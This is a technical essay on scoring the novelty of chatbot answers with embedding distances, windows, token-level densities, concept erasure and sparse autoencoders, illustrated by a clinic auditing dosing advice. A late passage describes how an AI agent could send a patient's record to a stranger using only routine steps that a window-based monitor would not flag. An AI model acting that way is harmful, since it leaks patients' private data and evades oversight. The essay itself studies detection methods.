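It is less clear why the score works. The plot of pattern collapse uses SimCSE vectors, while the trajectory score uses the generating model's states. SimCSE gives the bare answer "4" the same vector whatever the question, but the generating model's states also depend on the question, so the plot doesn't show that the states used in the score had collapsed. The final-layer distance still reached AUROCs of 0.78 and 0.79 on GPT2-XL, so that model's final states had kept a good deal of information about the dataset.

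The paper also offers a proof that pattern collapse makes paths more likely to differ, but the proof assumes that the layers' vectors are independent and drawn uniformly from an infinite space. No such uniform distribution exists, and the vectors aren't independent because each layer computes its vector from the previous layer's, so the experiments are better evidence than the proof.

Those experiments have two main limitations. Llama2's hidden states have 4,096 coordinates, so 600 problems are too few to give an invertible covariance matrix, and the scores depend on how the team approximated the inverse. The new datasets also contain different questions from MultiArith, and the score may have detected that difference. The pharmacist would need it to detect a new mistake in answering a familiar question, ideally with a much newer model.

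Later work on layer dynamics has not settled this. *Sampling-Free Uncertainty Quantification via Hidden State Dynamics in Language Models* (Bu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) uses changes between layers to predict whether an answer is correct. For each token, the method compares every layer's state with the final one by cosine similarity and finds where the similarity curve bends most sharply. It combines the curve's stability before the bend with its average slope afterwards. The states settled early in confident answers and fluctuated for longer in uncertain ones, which loosely matches early stabilization.

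On a set of school maths problems, Bu and colleagues' method separated correct from incorrect answers by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with an AUROC of 0.714. Semantic entropy, which measures how much the meanings of several sampled answers vary, reached 0.603. But the method has no reference set, so a mistake that the clinic has seen many times could score the same as a new one. Bu and colleagues didn't compare it with the trajectory score.

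### Which anomalies each layer registers

Li's 2022 experiments with RoBERTa, mentioned earlier, also show where in the network different anomalies register. Li fitted each layer's Gaussian to the token vectors of 1,000 ordinary English sentences and scored a test sentence by adding up its tokens' negative log densities. The normal and anomalous sentences usually differed in a single word:

| Anomaly | Example | Layers with a clear difference |
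|---|---|---|
| Grammatical | The cats "won't eating the food" | From layer 3 or 4 |
| Semantic | A plane "laughed on the runway" | Mostly from layer 9 |
| Common sense | "Prosecutors accuse sheriffs of committing a crime" | None |

In one semantic test, unlike the others, sentences such as one in which a pilot "amazed the airplane" had high scores in early layers. Li therefore warns that the distinction between grammar and meaning may not determine which layers give high scores.

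In the lower layers, the score depended strongly on word frequency, because rare words had vectors far from the mean. If a clinic used such a layer, a correct answer about a rarely mentioned drug might score higher than an answer giving the wrong dose of a common one.

Common-sense anomalies included swapped roles, such as a customer serving a waitress. At RoBERTa's best layer, the Gaussian gave the swapped sentence the higher score in 43% of pairs, which was not significantly different from chance. On the sheriffs example and similar pairs, it gave the odd sentence the higher score 48.5% of the time, also no better than chance. Yet when Li masked the critical word in those pairs, RoBERTa gave the sensible word a higher probability than the odd one 93.9% of the time.

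So RoBERTa could use information that the Gaussian score did not reflect. However, the masked-word test uses different hidden states, because the input no longer contains the critical word. It also scores only one position, while the Gaussian score sums over every token in the sentence. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether the hidden states used for the Gaussian score contained that information.

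### Absent or outweighed

A distance can miss an error for two reasons. The encoder may give the correct and incorrect answers the same vector. Or it may give them different vectors, but the difference is small compared with other differences between answers.

Suppose one coordinate of an answer's vector averages 0 for correct doses and 0.5 for wrong ones, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each group. If harmless rewording moves the vector by 3 in other directions, the reworded answer is farther from the correct answers in Euclidean distance than the wrong dose is. Mahalanobis distance divides the coordinate by its standard deviation, so the wrong dose is 5 standard deviations out and adds 25 to the squared distance. But with 512 coordinates, that is less than the standard deviation of familiar answers' squared distances, which is 32. A classifier that used only the relevant coordinate,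 with a threshold of 0.25, would be wrong less than 1% of the time.

A linear probe can find such a coordinate, or a weighted sum of several. The clinic could use one as follows:

1. Encode many correct answers and versions with a known error, leaving the encoder unchanged.
2. Train a linear classifier to tell the two groups apart from their vectors.
3. Test it on drugs and wordings that were not in its training data.
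4. Compute the distance score's AUROC on the same test answers.

If the probe succeeds and the distance fails, the representation contains the information, but other features outweigh it in the distance. This happened with the newsgroup Balachandran removed, where a classifier trained on labelled examples did far better than either distance.

A failed probe is harder to interpret. Suppose one coordinate records whether a patient's kidneys are failing and another records whether the answer recommends a full or half dose. A full dose is wrong for failing kidneys, and a half dose is wrong for healthy ones. No straight line separates the wrong combinations from the right ones, so a linear probe fails even though the vector contains both facts. A small non-linear classifier could separate them. Missing information would become the more likely explanation only if that classifier also failed despite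 plenty of training examples.

A successful probe can also be misleading. If every incorrect training answer contains "not", the probe may be detecting only that word. The clinic should include correct answers with "not" and incorrect answers without it.

Frias's matched comparison suggests that the strongest encoders record reversals but give them too little weight relative to ordinary rewording. The audited system's encoder may do the same, or it may not record reversals at all. Its near-chance results with cosine similarity are consistent with both explanations, and a probe could help decide between them.

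The pharmacist can make training examples for a probe by changing doses in old answers. If the probe detects those changes, she learns that the vectors record doses, but not whether they record a mistake nobody has thought to simulate.

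## What is lost when a long output becomes one vector?

Frias reversed an instruction by changing "Withhold" to "Administer", which replaced one of 11 distinct words. A chatbot's answer can run to 1,000 tokens, and a wrong dose may take up only 20 of them. If the clinic pools each answer into a single vector and scores that, the error can affect the score only through its effect on the vector.

### Averaging, last-token vectors and truncation

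Averaging gives each of T token vectors a weight of 1/T, so if 20 tokens in a 1,000-token output state the wrong dose, they get 2% of the weight. An average also ignores the order of the vectors. Swapping the names in "full dose for Ann, half dose for Ben" changes the average only to the extent that the network has recorded the difference in the individual token vectors. If those vectors didn't depend on context, the average would stay the same.

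For a 1,000-token output, a last-token vector keeps one state and drops the other 999. Earlier content reaches that state only if the attention layers carry it there. Many of the chatbot's answers might also end with the same line, such as "Ask your pharmacist if you are unsure", which would make their last states more alike.

Tuyls and colleagues got much better results with averaged vectors than with last-token vectors. But their task was to pick varied responses to a prompt, which doesn't test whether either vector reflects a mistake confined to one sentence.

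Truncation drops everything after a fixed number of tokens. *Jina Embeddings 2* (2023) traces such limits to BERT, the architecture behind most open encoders at the time, and presents an encoder that accepts 8,192 tokens. Some widely used encoders stop at 512, so two answers that differ only after that point get identical vectors. If a 20-token error is equally likely to start anywhere in a 1,000-token answer, it falls entirely beyond that limit about 48% of the time. Encoding software often cuts the text without a warning, so the clinic should count tokens before encoding.

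### How averaging dilutes an error

Consider the direction in which the error moves a token's vector. Suppose familiar tokens vary along it with standard deviation σ, independently of one another, and the error shifts k of the T tokens by δ. Then

shift of the average = kδ/T

standard deviation of the average = σ/√T

signal = shift / standard deviation = kδ/(σ√T)

With k = 20, δ = σ and T = 1,000, the signal is 20/√1,000, or 0.63 standard deviations. The same error in a 100-token answer would give a signal of 2 standard deviations.

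This calculation leaves out differences between whole answers, for instance in subject. Let these add variation with standard deviation τ, which doesn't shrink as answers get longer. The signal becomes

(kδ/T) / √(τ² + σ²/T)

When τ dominates, the signal is close to kδ/(τT), so doubling the length T halves it. In the example, a τ of only σ/10 lowers the signal from 0.63 to 0.19.

Neighbouring tokens usually have related vectors, so the noise in a real average shrinks more slowly than σ/√T. But an error can also affect the states of later tokens, so more than 20 may shift. The formula is therefore a guide to how length matters, and a team would have to measure the signal on its own answers.

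### Length and changes of subject

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, derive a related result for sentences. If a text's vector is the average of m sentence vectors of length 1, and the average cosine distance between those sentences is D, then the average cosine distance from a sentence to the text is

1 − √(1 − D(m − 1)/m)

This is 0.05 for ten similar sentences with D = 0.1, and 0.26 for ten varied ones with D = 0.5. The more subjects an answer covers, the less its vector resembles any of its sentences.

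Real encoders process the whole text at once instead of averaging separate sentence vectors, but they behaved similarly. Gao and colleagues joined arXiv sentences into 600 texts of ten sentences each and encoded them with bge-large. The distance between a text and its sentences rose with the variety of the sentences (Spearman correlation 0.88).

Averaging sentence vectors also brings texts closer together. If sentences in a collection have an average cosine distance of 0.6, about what bge-large gives, and each text's vector is the mean of ten random sentences, the average distance between texts falls to about 0.13. Long answers that cover many subjects would tend to look familiar, while a short answer about one drug could look novel.

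Earlier researchers attributed this crowding to length, because attention smooths out differences between tokens more strongly in long texts. To separate length from changes of subject, Gao and colleagues lengthened each sentence by repeating it, adding the sentences that followed it, or adding random sentences from the same collection. When arXiv texts grew from one sentence to ten, adding random sentences reduced the average distance between texts about three times as much as repetition did. So length has some effect of its own, but mixed content matters more.

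They also searched for a sentence's nearest neighbour before and after lengthening the texts. When they lengthened the texts by repetition, the result almost never changed. When they added the following sentences or random ones, it stayed the same only about 70% of the time, and less often as the texts grew. The test probably overstates the damage, because when each text contains ten consecutive sentences, the same sentence appears in up to ten texts, and the test counts it as a failure if the search returns a different one of them.

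Embeddings that crowd together needn't spoil a ranking. The average distance between single sentences was about 0.2 with one encoder and 0.8 with another, yet Gao and colleagues describe their practical performance as broadly comparable. A ranking becomes less reliable when some texts move closer together than others, as happens when a file mixes long and short answers. Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, also found a preference for shorter documents in controlled tests of two retrieval models, Dragon+ and Contriever. With such a model, a short answer on file might rank as the nearest neighbour of a new output, ahead of a longer answer that contains the same mistake.

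### Where in the answer the error falls

Encoders also tend to give the start of a text more influence than the rest. *An Empirical Study of Position Bias in Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) compared the vector of a full text with vectors of its parts. With OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, the cosine similarity on one dataset was 0.87 for the beginning, 0.75 for the middle and 0.73 for the end. On another, the similarities were 0.90, 0.74 and 0.78.

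An output's vector may resemble its opening partly because writers often put the main point first, but two other experiments suggest that position itself also matters. Lee, Goel and Ramchandran (2024), in *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models*, inserted irrelevant text or deleted text at different positions. Changes at the start lowered the similarity to the original by up to 12.3% more than changes at the end. *Dwell in the Beginning* (2024) cut documents into ten equal parts and found that similarity to the whole tended to fall from the first part to the last, even in encoders that average their token vectors. Equal weights in the average don't guarantee equal influence, because each token's final vector already contains information from other tokens.

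The cause is uncertain. *Positional Bias in Multimodal Embedding Models* (2025) lists several possibilities from earlier work, including contrastive training, writers' habit of putting key facts first, and truncation of the training texts.

For the clinic, a wrong dose in the closing instructions may change the vector less than the same mistake in the first sentence would, or even less than a harmless change to the opening, such as a friendly greeting.

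### How much can one vector hold?

An encoder with 384 coordinates produces a vector of 384 numbers whether the answer has 20 tokens or 2,000. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) calls this an information bottleneck. Weller, Boratko and colleagues prove a limit on what a search with such vectors can return in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (2025).

In their setting, a query and n documents are vectors of length 1, and a search returns the s documents with the largest dot products. They ask how many coordinates d are needed if some query must exist for every possible set of s documents, with each returned document scoring at least 2γ above every other. Queries for different sets must then lie at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around the queries can't overlap, and a ball of radius 1 + γ has room for at most (1 + 1/γ)^d of them. Since there are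 C(n, s) possible sets,

d ≥ log C(n, s) / log(1 + 1/γ)

With γ = 0.1, vectors need at least 233 coordinates to allow a search to return any possible set of 100 documents from 10,000. They need at least 3,296 to allow any set of 1,000 from a million, while the largest encoders used in research produce vectors with about 4,096.

The number of coordinates needed is higher than the bound. Weller and colleagues optimised document and query vectors directly, without any text or encoder, until every pair of documents could be returned. They needed more than 18 coordinates for 100 documents, where the bound is 4. Based on a curve they fitted to such results, returning every pair among 300 documents would take about 33. The clinic's file is small enough that even a 384-coordinate encoder should have more than enough coordinates for this test.

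An encoder may not make good use of the room a vector has. Weller and colleagues also built LIMIT, a dataset of simple statements about what people like, with questions such as who likes apples. According to the summary *Retrieval Faces Hard Limits*, three single-vector models placed only about 10% to 19% of the correct documents among their first 100 results. ModernColBERT, which keeps a vector for every token, found 65%, and a keyword search found nearly 90%. The failure may be due partly to training and partly to the number of coordinates. Either way, when an answer contains many separate instructions, a single vector may not keep each of them easy to find.

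### Scoring windows instead of whole answers

The clinic could instead cut each answer into windows, encode each window separately and score it against windows from the answers on file. If a 50-token window contains the whole 20-token error, the signal is 20/√50, or 2.8 standard deviations, compared with 0.63 for the full answer.

But a 1,000-token answer has 20 such windows, and each can raise a false alarm. Suppose the clinic flags an answer when any window scores above 2.83, the exact signal in this example. A clean window does so 0.23% of the time if scores are normally distributed. With 20 independent clean windows, the chance of at least one false alarm is

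1 − (1 − 0.0023)²⁰ ≈ 0.046

That would mean about 460 false alarms in 10,000 clean answers, more than four times what the pharmacist can read. A fair comparison sets both methods to the same false alarm rate:

| False alarms among clean answers | Errors found by the whole-answer score | Errors found by the highest window |
|---|---|---|
| 4.6% | 15% | 52% |
| 1% | 5% | 33% |

So windows remain much better at catching this error, even after accounting for the extra false alarms. At the 1% rate, they would fill the pharmacist's 100 places with false alarms and still miss two thirds of the errors.

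These figures assume that the clinic knows which direction the error moves the vector. A distance measured in practice also includes noise from hundreds of other directions, so both methods would find fewer errors.

A window boundary can also split the error in half, leaving each window with a signal of only 1.4. Starting a new window every 25 tokens ensures that some 50-token window contains the whole error, but it also raises the number of windows to 39 and the false alarm rate at the original threshold to as much as 8.7%.

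The best window is about as long as the error. A 20-token window would give a signal of 4.5, but the clinic doesn't know the length of an error it hasn't seen. Short windows work poorly for an error spread thinly over the answer. If all 1,000 tokens shifted by a tenth of σ, the whole answer would have a signal of 3.2 and a 50-token window only 0.7.

To rank answers, the clinic needs to reduce each answer's window scores to one number. The maximum responds to a single bad sentence, but also to a single harmless oddity, such as a rare drug name. Averaging the three highest scores reduces the effect of one odd window, but also that of an isolated error. If an error raises only the highest score by 3, the average rises by 1.

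Taking the maximum also tends to give long answers higher scores. If clean windows have standard normal scores, the highest of 4 averages 1.0 and the highest of 20 averages 1.9. A clean 1,000-token answer, with 20 windows, would therefore usually outrank a clean 200-token answer, with 4. The clinic can correct for this by comparing each answer's score with those of familiar answers of similar length that it left out of the reference set.

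The reference windows should be about as long as the new ones. In *LLM Review*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) scored machine-written science fiction against 1,003 classic novels. Their encoder had a 512-token limit, so they cut the novels into chunks of about 250 words. They scored single generated sentences by their cosine distance to the nearest chunk. Chunking avoids truncation, but by the formula for averaged sentences, a sentence copied from a chunk of ten varied sentences could still score about 0.26. The average scores in their main comparison ran from 0.345 to 0.441, so part of that apparent novelty may come from the difference in length.

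### Evidence from token-level distances

The smallest possible window is one token. Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*, tested Mahalanobis distance at this level:

1. Collect the hidden states of tokens from answers that meet a standard of correctness.
2. Compute their mean and covariance at each layer.
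3. Compute every new token's squared Mahalanobis distance from that mean.
4. Average the distances over the answer.

Averaging the tokens' squared distances differs from taking the distance of the average vector. If an error pushes some tokens one way and others the opposite way, their shifts cancel in the average vector, but their squared distances still add up. Squaring also gives more weight to tokens that lie far out. In the earlier example with a single direction, shifting 20 tokens by 3σ would raise the average squared distance by 4 standard deviations and move the average vector by 1.9. Shifting them by only 1σ would raise the average squared distance by 0.45 standard deviations and move the average vector by 0.63.

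Vazhentsev and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on eleven datasets. They measured how well each method ranked low-quality answers first, on a scale where 1 is a perfect order and 0 is random. Distances computed from one vector per answer usually scored close to or below zero. Token-level distances did better on every dataset except one collection of dialogue summaries, where the methods were about equal. Middle layers usually worked best.

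Restricting the reference tokens to those from correct answers improved the result by 0.2 to 0.3 on TruthfulQA and on MedQUAD, a set of medical questions. This gain might not carry over to a pharmacist looking for new mistakes, because she would also want the known mistakes in her reference set.

The team then trained a linear regression to combine the relative distances from different layers with the probability of the answer. On MedQUAD, the regression scored 0.575 by an automatic measure of factual agreement, compared with 0.356 for the probability alone. When they trained it only on other datasets, its score fell to 0.304, so its advantage on medical questions depended on graded answers from the same task.

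Vazhentsev and colleagues also tried to detect false claims within longer answers by Mistral 7B. A trained version of the token-level distance had an AUROC of 0.647, compared with 0.716 for a score based on word probabilities and 0.750 for the best combination of the two kinds of score. They did not test the highest token score or the highest window score, so their results support measuring distances before pooling more than any particular way of finding one bad passage.

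### Errors that no window contains

Besta, Paleari and colleagues (2024), in *CHECKEMBED*, argue for comparing whole answers because a fluent text may contain faulty reasoning, an invented definition or a misleading paraphrase that spans too many sentences to fit in a short window. Their method, CheckEmbed, runs the same question through a language model several times, encodes each complete reply and measures the cosine similarity between replies. Low or uneven similarities suggest that the model is unreliable on that question. CheckEmbed has no file of earlier answers, so it measures disagreement between replies instead of novelty.

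CheckEmbed was tested on machine-written biographies in which people had labelled every sentence for accuracy. With six encoders, its scores had Spearman correlations with passage accuracy of between 0.726 and 0.762. SelfCheckGPT, which checks a passage sentence by sentence against other replies, reached 0.738 in its strongest version. CheckEmbed was more than 30 times as fast.

This is good evidence that whole-answer vectors can track overall accuracy. But the accuracy score was an average over sentences, which suits a method that pools the whole text. A passage with nine accurate sentences and one dangerous one would score 0.9 out of 1.

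Another experiment by Besta and colleagues fits the dilution argument better. They had a language model summarise legal articles and deliberately include one to ten factual mistakes. CheckEmbed's scores differed clearly from those of correct summaries only when there were more than five mistakes. For scientific descriptions, a single mistake was enough. The number of mistakes a whole-answer vector can miss therefore depends heavily on the material.

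Windows of any practical size can miss a contradiction between distant passages. Suppose an answer begins by telling a patient with failing kidneys to halve the dose, then lists the full dose in a schedule 600 words later. Both passages have close matches in correct answers on file, so neither window looks new. The whole-answer vector averages over both passages, but it may not record that they conflict. The policy's own hidden states might help, since each state in the schedule also depends on the earlier advice. The clinic could run the complete answer through the policy, then average the states within each window.

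Transcripts of AI agents make both problems worse. In a 100,000-token transcript, the 20-token error has a signal of 0.06 in the overall average. The 50-token window containing it still has a signal of 2.8, but there are now 2,000 windows. Keeping false alarms at 5% per transcript requires a threshold of about 4.05, which that window would exceed only 11% of the time.

An agent can also do something new without taking any unusual step. Suppose the clinic's agent opens a patient's record, saves a copy, looks up an address and sends an email with an attachment. It has done each of these many times for legitimate reasons, so every window closely matches one from an earlier transcript, even if this time the agent sends the record to a stranger. The average over the whole transcript may look ordinary too, because legitimate transcripts contain the same steps in other combinations.

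## Can outputs or vectors be changed so that content counts for more?

Cutting answers into windows keeps a short error from being averaged out, but each window's vector still reflects tone as well as content. The clinic can try to give content more weight at four points: in the text before encoding, inside the encoder, in the finished vectors, or after a search for similar answers on file.

### Restating every answer in one form

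The clinic could have a language model rewrite every answer, old and new, as a short record with fixed fields, and then encode the records. Bhushan and colleagues similarly searched with summaries of code instead of the code itself. In *Beyond "Not Novel Enough"*, Afzal, Nakov and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1 to combine each peer reviewer's comments on novelty into one assessment in a uniform style, because stylistic differences would have biased the comparison with machine-written assessments.

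Suppose the clinic's fields are the patient's condition and the dose. Answer B (old error, casual wording) says "Yeah, just take 5 grams, you'll be fine" and becomes "Dose: 5 g", much like the records of the milligram errors on file. Answer C (new error, leaflet wording) could become any of three records:

| What the restating model does | Record for answer C | How the record looks |
|---|---|---|
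| Copies the advice | Kidney failure; full dose | New |
| Leaves out the patient's condition | Full dose | Familiar |
| Corrects the advice | Kidney failure; half dose | Familiar, if the file holds correct answers |

In the coordinates used earlier, a faithful restatement lowers B from 4 to about 0 and leaves C at 3. The other two restatements lower both B and C to about 0.

If the form has no field for the patient's condition, every record omits it, so whoever designs the form has to guess where new errors will occur. The restating model may also correct errors as it restates them, and this risk may grow with its medical knowledge. Nobody appears to have measured how often restatement removes an error. If it removed one kidney error in five, no encoder could recover those errors from the records. The clinic can tell the model to copy doses and instructions word for word, and can check whether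 errors already on file survive restatement.

### Splitting answers into claims

Ai, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *NOVASCORE*, score each claim in a document separately. For every new document, their system, NovaScore, works as follows:

1. GPT-4o lists the document's claims, writes a summary, and marks the claims that the summary mentions.
2. A sentence encoder finds up to five claims from earlier documents with a cosine similarity of at least 0.6.
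3. GPT-4o judges whether those earlier claims entail the new one, meaning that a typical reader of them would conclude that it is most likely true. If so, the claim counts as familiar.
4. The system adds up the weights of the new claims and divides by the total number of claims. A claim in the summary has a weight of 1, and other claims can have less.

The entailment step can catch a reversal that vector distance misses. "Halve the dose" doesn't entail "Do not halve the dose", so the reversed advice should count as new even if the two vectors are nearly identical.

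Two annotators labelled the claims in 32 news articles as new or familiar. The entailment judge agreed with them on 94% of claims. A simpler rule, which counted a claim as familiar if the encoder found a match above 0.6, agreed on 83%. The entailment judge's advantage was smaller for whole documents. On one collection of 500 articles, the score's correlation with human labels was 0.626 with the entailment judge and 0.545 with the simpler rule. On another collection, the correlations were 0.476 with the judge and 0.447 with the rule.

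Each collection took about 2.5 million GPT-4o tokens, or 5,000 per article. At that rate, 10,000 chatbot answers would take 50 million tokens, though short answers would need fewer.

The annotators found no incorrect claims among those GPT-4o had extracted, but they didn't check whether it had missed any, and a missed claim can't raise the score. Splitting can also separate facts that are dangerous only together. For example, "The patient's kidneys are failing" and "Take the full dose" may each have a close match on file. Ai and colleagues reduce this risk by letting one claim combine the facts needed for a single message, even when those facts come from several sentences.

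The final score dilutes a single error much as pooling does. If one claim in ten is new, the answer scores at most 0.1, and less if the summary leaves that claim out. The pharmacist would be better off reading the list of new claims than ranking answers by this score.

### Telling the encoder what to compare

Some recent encoders accept an instruction, such as "Compare these answers by the kind of mistake", along with the text. Their developers train them contrastively on texts paired with instructions, so that the same two texts can be close under one instruction and far apart under another.

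Luo and Chatziafratis (2026), in *Lend Me Your Eyes*, tested whether encoders follow instructions about which aspect of a text to compare. In one test, customer messages share either an emotion or a need, and the encoder has to place a message closer to the one that matches it on the aspect named in the instruction. An encoder that ignores the instruction scores 100, and one that always follows it scores 200. The instruction-trained Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B scored 190.

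But the same encoder failed when every pair of sentences came with its own instruction. Its similarities correlated with human ratings at −0.017, no better than ignoring the instructions. Luo and Chatziafratis speculate that training with one instruction per task teaches an encoder to shift all of a task's vectors instead of picking out the words that matter. A completely uniform shift would leave Euclidean distances unchanged, so the score of 190 shows that the instruction does more than that, at least for a broad contrast like emotion against need.

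In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked an older instruction-trained encoder to group 1,000 solutions to school maths problems by a less obvious aspect, their style of step-by-step reasoning. It grouped them by subject instead (time, money and counting objects). A kind of dosing mistake may be more like a style of reasoning than a subject, so the clinic shouldn't assume that an instruction to compare mistakes will work.

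Checking whether an instruction brings matching texts closer also isn't enough. *Your Prompt Should Do More* (2026) measured how retrieval instructions moved the vectors of several encoders. With a small Qwen encoder, the gain in similarity from a relevant instruction did not correspond to how well retrieval worked. On both datasets in that comparison, instructions that moved the vectors further tended to give worse retrieval.

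### Borrowing attention from a language model

Luo and Chatziafratis also propose a way to make an ordinary encoder follow instructions without training it. Their method, Attention Relay, has three steps:

1. Give a language model the text followed by the question, and record how much attention it pays to each token of the text when it is about to answer.
2. Multiply the encoder's own pooling weights by these attention weights.
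3. Rescale the products to add up to 1, and pool the encoder's token vectors with them.

With attention from the small language model Qwen3-1.7B, the encoder bge-large's score on the customer messages rose from 100 to 157.8. Its correlation on the sentence pairs with individual instructions rose from 0 to 0.203.

This directly addresses the dilution of short errors. In the earlier example, a wrong dose takes up 20 of 1,000 tokens and produces a signal of 0.63 standard deviations in the average. If the language model put half its attention on those 20 tokens, spread evenly, and the other half on the remaining 980, the signal would be

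0.5 / √(20 × 0.025² + 980 × 0.00051²) ≈ 4.4

That is nearly as good as a window that exactly fits the error, and the clinic wouldn't need to know the error's length.

In a further test on New York Times articles, a linear probe could identify an article's country from the ordinary vectors with 94% to 96% accuracy. Relaying attention left this accuracy almost unchanged, but a score for how well the articles clustered by country rose 15 to 27 points on a 100-point scale. The ordinary vectors already contained the country information, though other features had outweighed it.

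For four of the five encoders, the gain was two to six times larger when the article named the country than when it only implied it. Answer C may never mention kidneys, since the error can be that it ignores them. Then there are no words about kidneys to weight more heavily, though the language model might still focus on the dose. The pharmacist must already have thought of the error to ask a question such as "Is this dose safe for the patient's kidneys?"

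### Erasing a known nuisance from the vectors

The pharmacist can name the differences she wants to ignore, such as tone or language, even though she can't name an error she hasn't seen. Linear concept erasure removes such a difference from vectors that have already been computed. *LEACE* (2023) derived the standard formula, which changes the vectors as little as possible while preventing any linear classifier from detecting the chosen attribute.

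With two groups, for example casual and leaflet answers, let m be the difference between their mean vectors. Let μ and S be the mean and covariance of all the vectors together. The erased version of a vector z is

z′ = z − m × [mᵀ S⁻¹ (z − μ)] / [mᵀ S⁻¹ m]

The fraction measures how far z lies along the difference between the groups, and the formula subtracts that amount. If z moves by m, the fraction rises by 1, so z′ stays the same. The two groups therefore end up with the same mean. With k groups, erasure removes at most k − 1 directions.

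Erasure leaves no variance in the removed direction, so a clinic that uses Mahalanobis distance has to leave that direction out or add the small constant ε from earlier. Either way, the direction adds nothing to the score. This avoids the problem of uniform wording, where the tiny spread of leaflet answers along the wording axis gave B a score of 64.

Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium Is Not the Message*, tested erasure on ten encoders. In one set of tests, they pooled summaries of the same court cases from different sources or in different languages and searched for each summary's counterpart. The table gives the share of searches that ranked the counterpart first:

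| Summaries and erased attribute | Encoder | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss cases in German and Italian, language | E5-large | 17.5% | 82.6% |
| Swiss cases in German and Italian, language | MiniLM | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| US cases from LexisNexis and Wikipedia, source | E5-small | 17.6% | 35.3% |
| US cases from LexisNexis and Oyez, source | E5-small | 56.3% | 78.9% |

The first two rows differ only in the encoder. Erasure can only uncover information already in the vectors. E5-large is multilingual, and its vectors evidently contained the shared content before erasure. MiniLM still found almost nothing after erasure, which suggests that its vectors contained little of that content.

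Fan and colleagues also applied erasers fitted on one collection to unrelated retrieval and sentence-similarity tasks, and average performance did not drop.

### When erasure removes too much or too little

The formula can't separate tone from content that varies with tone. Suppose that, within each group, wording and content are uncorrelated and each have a standard deviation of 1. If casual and leaflet answers differ only in wording, erasure lowers B from 4 to 0 and leaves C at 3. If casual answers also concern different drugs, so that the groups differ as much in content as in wording, m points halfway between the wording and content axes. Erasure then lowers B to 4/√2 ≈ 2.8 and C to 3/√2 ≈ 2.1, so B is again higher than C.

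The paraphrases discussed earlier can avoid this problem. If every leaflet answer in the labelled set has a casual rewrite with the same content, the difference between the group means reflects little besides tone and the rewriting model's own tendencies.

The method can also fail when there are too many labels. Fan and colleagues removed the source from English news articles that came from dozens of outlets, many with only a handful of articles, but retrieval did not improve. They suggest merging similar outlets into broader groups first.

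Erasure may leave traces that other methods can still detect. Kiepura, Ash and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?*, erased the language signal from embeddings of Swiss court summaries in three languages. A linear classifier then identified the language with an AUROC of only 0.577, but a small neural network reached 0.923. A nearest-neighbour score might pick up such traces too. They did little harm in this case, as the share of counterparts found among the first ten search results still rose from 49.2% to 96.9%.

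The same paper describes an erasure method that doesn't need existing labels. It groups the vectors into clusters and uses cluster membership as the label. On the Swiss summaries, this worked as well as using the true language labels. On US court summaries from three sources, encoded with MiniLM, the clusters hardly matched the sources. The share of counterparts in the first ten results rose only from 69.7% to 71.5%, compared with 74.9% when true labels were used.

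When used for a novelty score, unlabelled erasure could also remove what the pharmacist is looking for, because the clearest clusters among the clinic's answers might be groups of drugs or kinds of error. Kiepura and colleagues tested only language and document source, so it's unclear how well their results apply to tone.

Even perfect erasure only moves B down the queue. Like adding paraphrases, it does nothing to raise C's score.

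### Choosing which features count

Erasure removes a direction that nobody has to interpret. A sparse autoencoder instead turns a hidden state into a long list of features, most of them zero for any given token, that people can often recognise. From a hidden state x it computes

a = σ(W x + b)

Here, a holds the feature values, W and b are learned, and σ is a function that sets many values to zero. Training rewards the network for reconstructing x from a and for using few features at once. For example, one feature might be active mainly on words about dogs.

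Jiang and colleagues built text vectors from an existing autoencoder with 65,536 features, trained on a middle-to-late layer of Llama 3.3 70B. A language model had labeled most of the features by comparing phrases that activated each one with phrases that didn't. For each text, they kept each feature's highest value over all tokens. A feature that is active on only one token of a 1,000-token answer therefore keeps its full value, which averaging would dilute.

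A user can then keep only the features whose labels fit the purpose. Using the 500 features with labels closest to "step by step reasoning" grouped the maths solutions by how people had written them, such as those using "First" and "Then". The instruction-trained encoder had failed at this task. On 960 artificial news paragraphs that varied in topic, sentiment, time frame and writing style, the feature vectors also separated each aspect more precisely than the other encoders did.

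To compare texts, the team recorded which features were active in each text and computed Jaccard similarity on those features, as Frias did on words. Suppose C shares 40 features with a correct answer, but only C has "full dose" and only the correct answer has "half dose". Their similarity is 40/42, or 0.95. If the pharmacist keeps only features about patients and doses, and four of the shared features remain, the similarity falls to 4/6, or 0.67.

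However, she has to decide what to keep before she knows the error. Dropping features for greetings, lists and tone is safer than keeping only those she expects to matter, because a new error may involve a feature she didn't expect. The autoencoder may also lack the feature she needs. Its developer had removed many features related to harm, and a clinic might need some of them. There may be features for kidney failure and for a full dose but none for a full dose given despite kidney failure.

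Automatic selection also has drawbacks. Kiepura and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on finished document vectors and used 32 of the autoencoders' features to choose directions to erase. On a collection of bills, executive orders and news, this hid the source better than removing only the direction of greatest variance (a linear classifier's AUROC was 0.713, compared with 0.892). But the resulting clusters matched the documents' topics less well, with a purity of 0.263 compared with 0.318.

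### Letting a language model judge the nearest neighbours

The clinic can also keep the vectors unchanged and use them only to find similar old answers. A language model then compares the new answer with those old ones and checks whether it repeats one of their mistakes.

Shahid, Radensky and colleagues (2025), in *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas*, built such a system for research proposals, called the Idea Novelty Checker:

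1. Collect candidate papers by searching for keywords and for passages similar to the idea.
2. Keep the 100 papers whose vectors are closest to the idea's vector.
3. Have a language model choose the ten that best match the idea's purpose, mechanism, evaluation and field of application.
4. Have a language model decide whether the idea is new compared with those ten, guided by 15 examples that experts had labelled.

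When the final step was given the same ten papers as the experts, its output matched their labels for 81% of 32 ideas. These experts had also supplied the examples, which may have raised the match rate.

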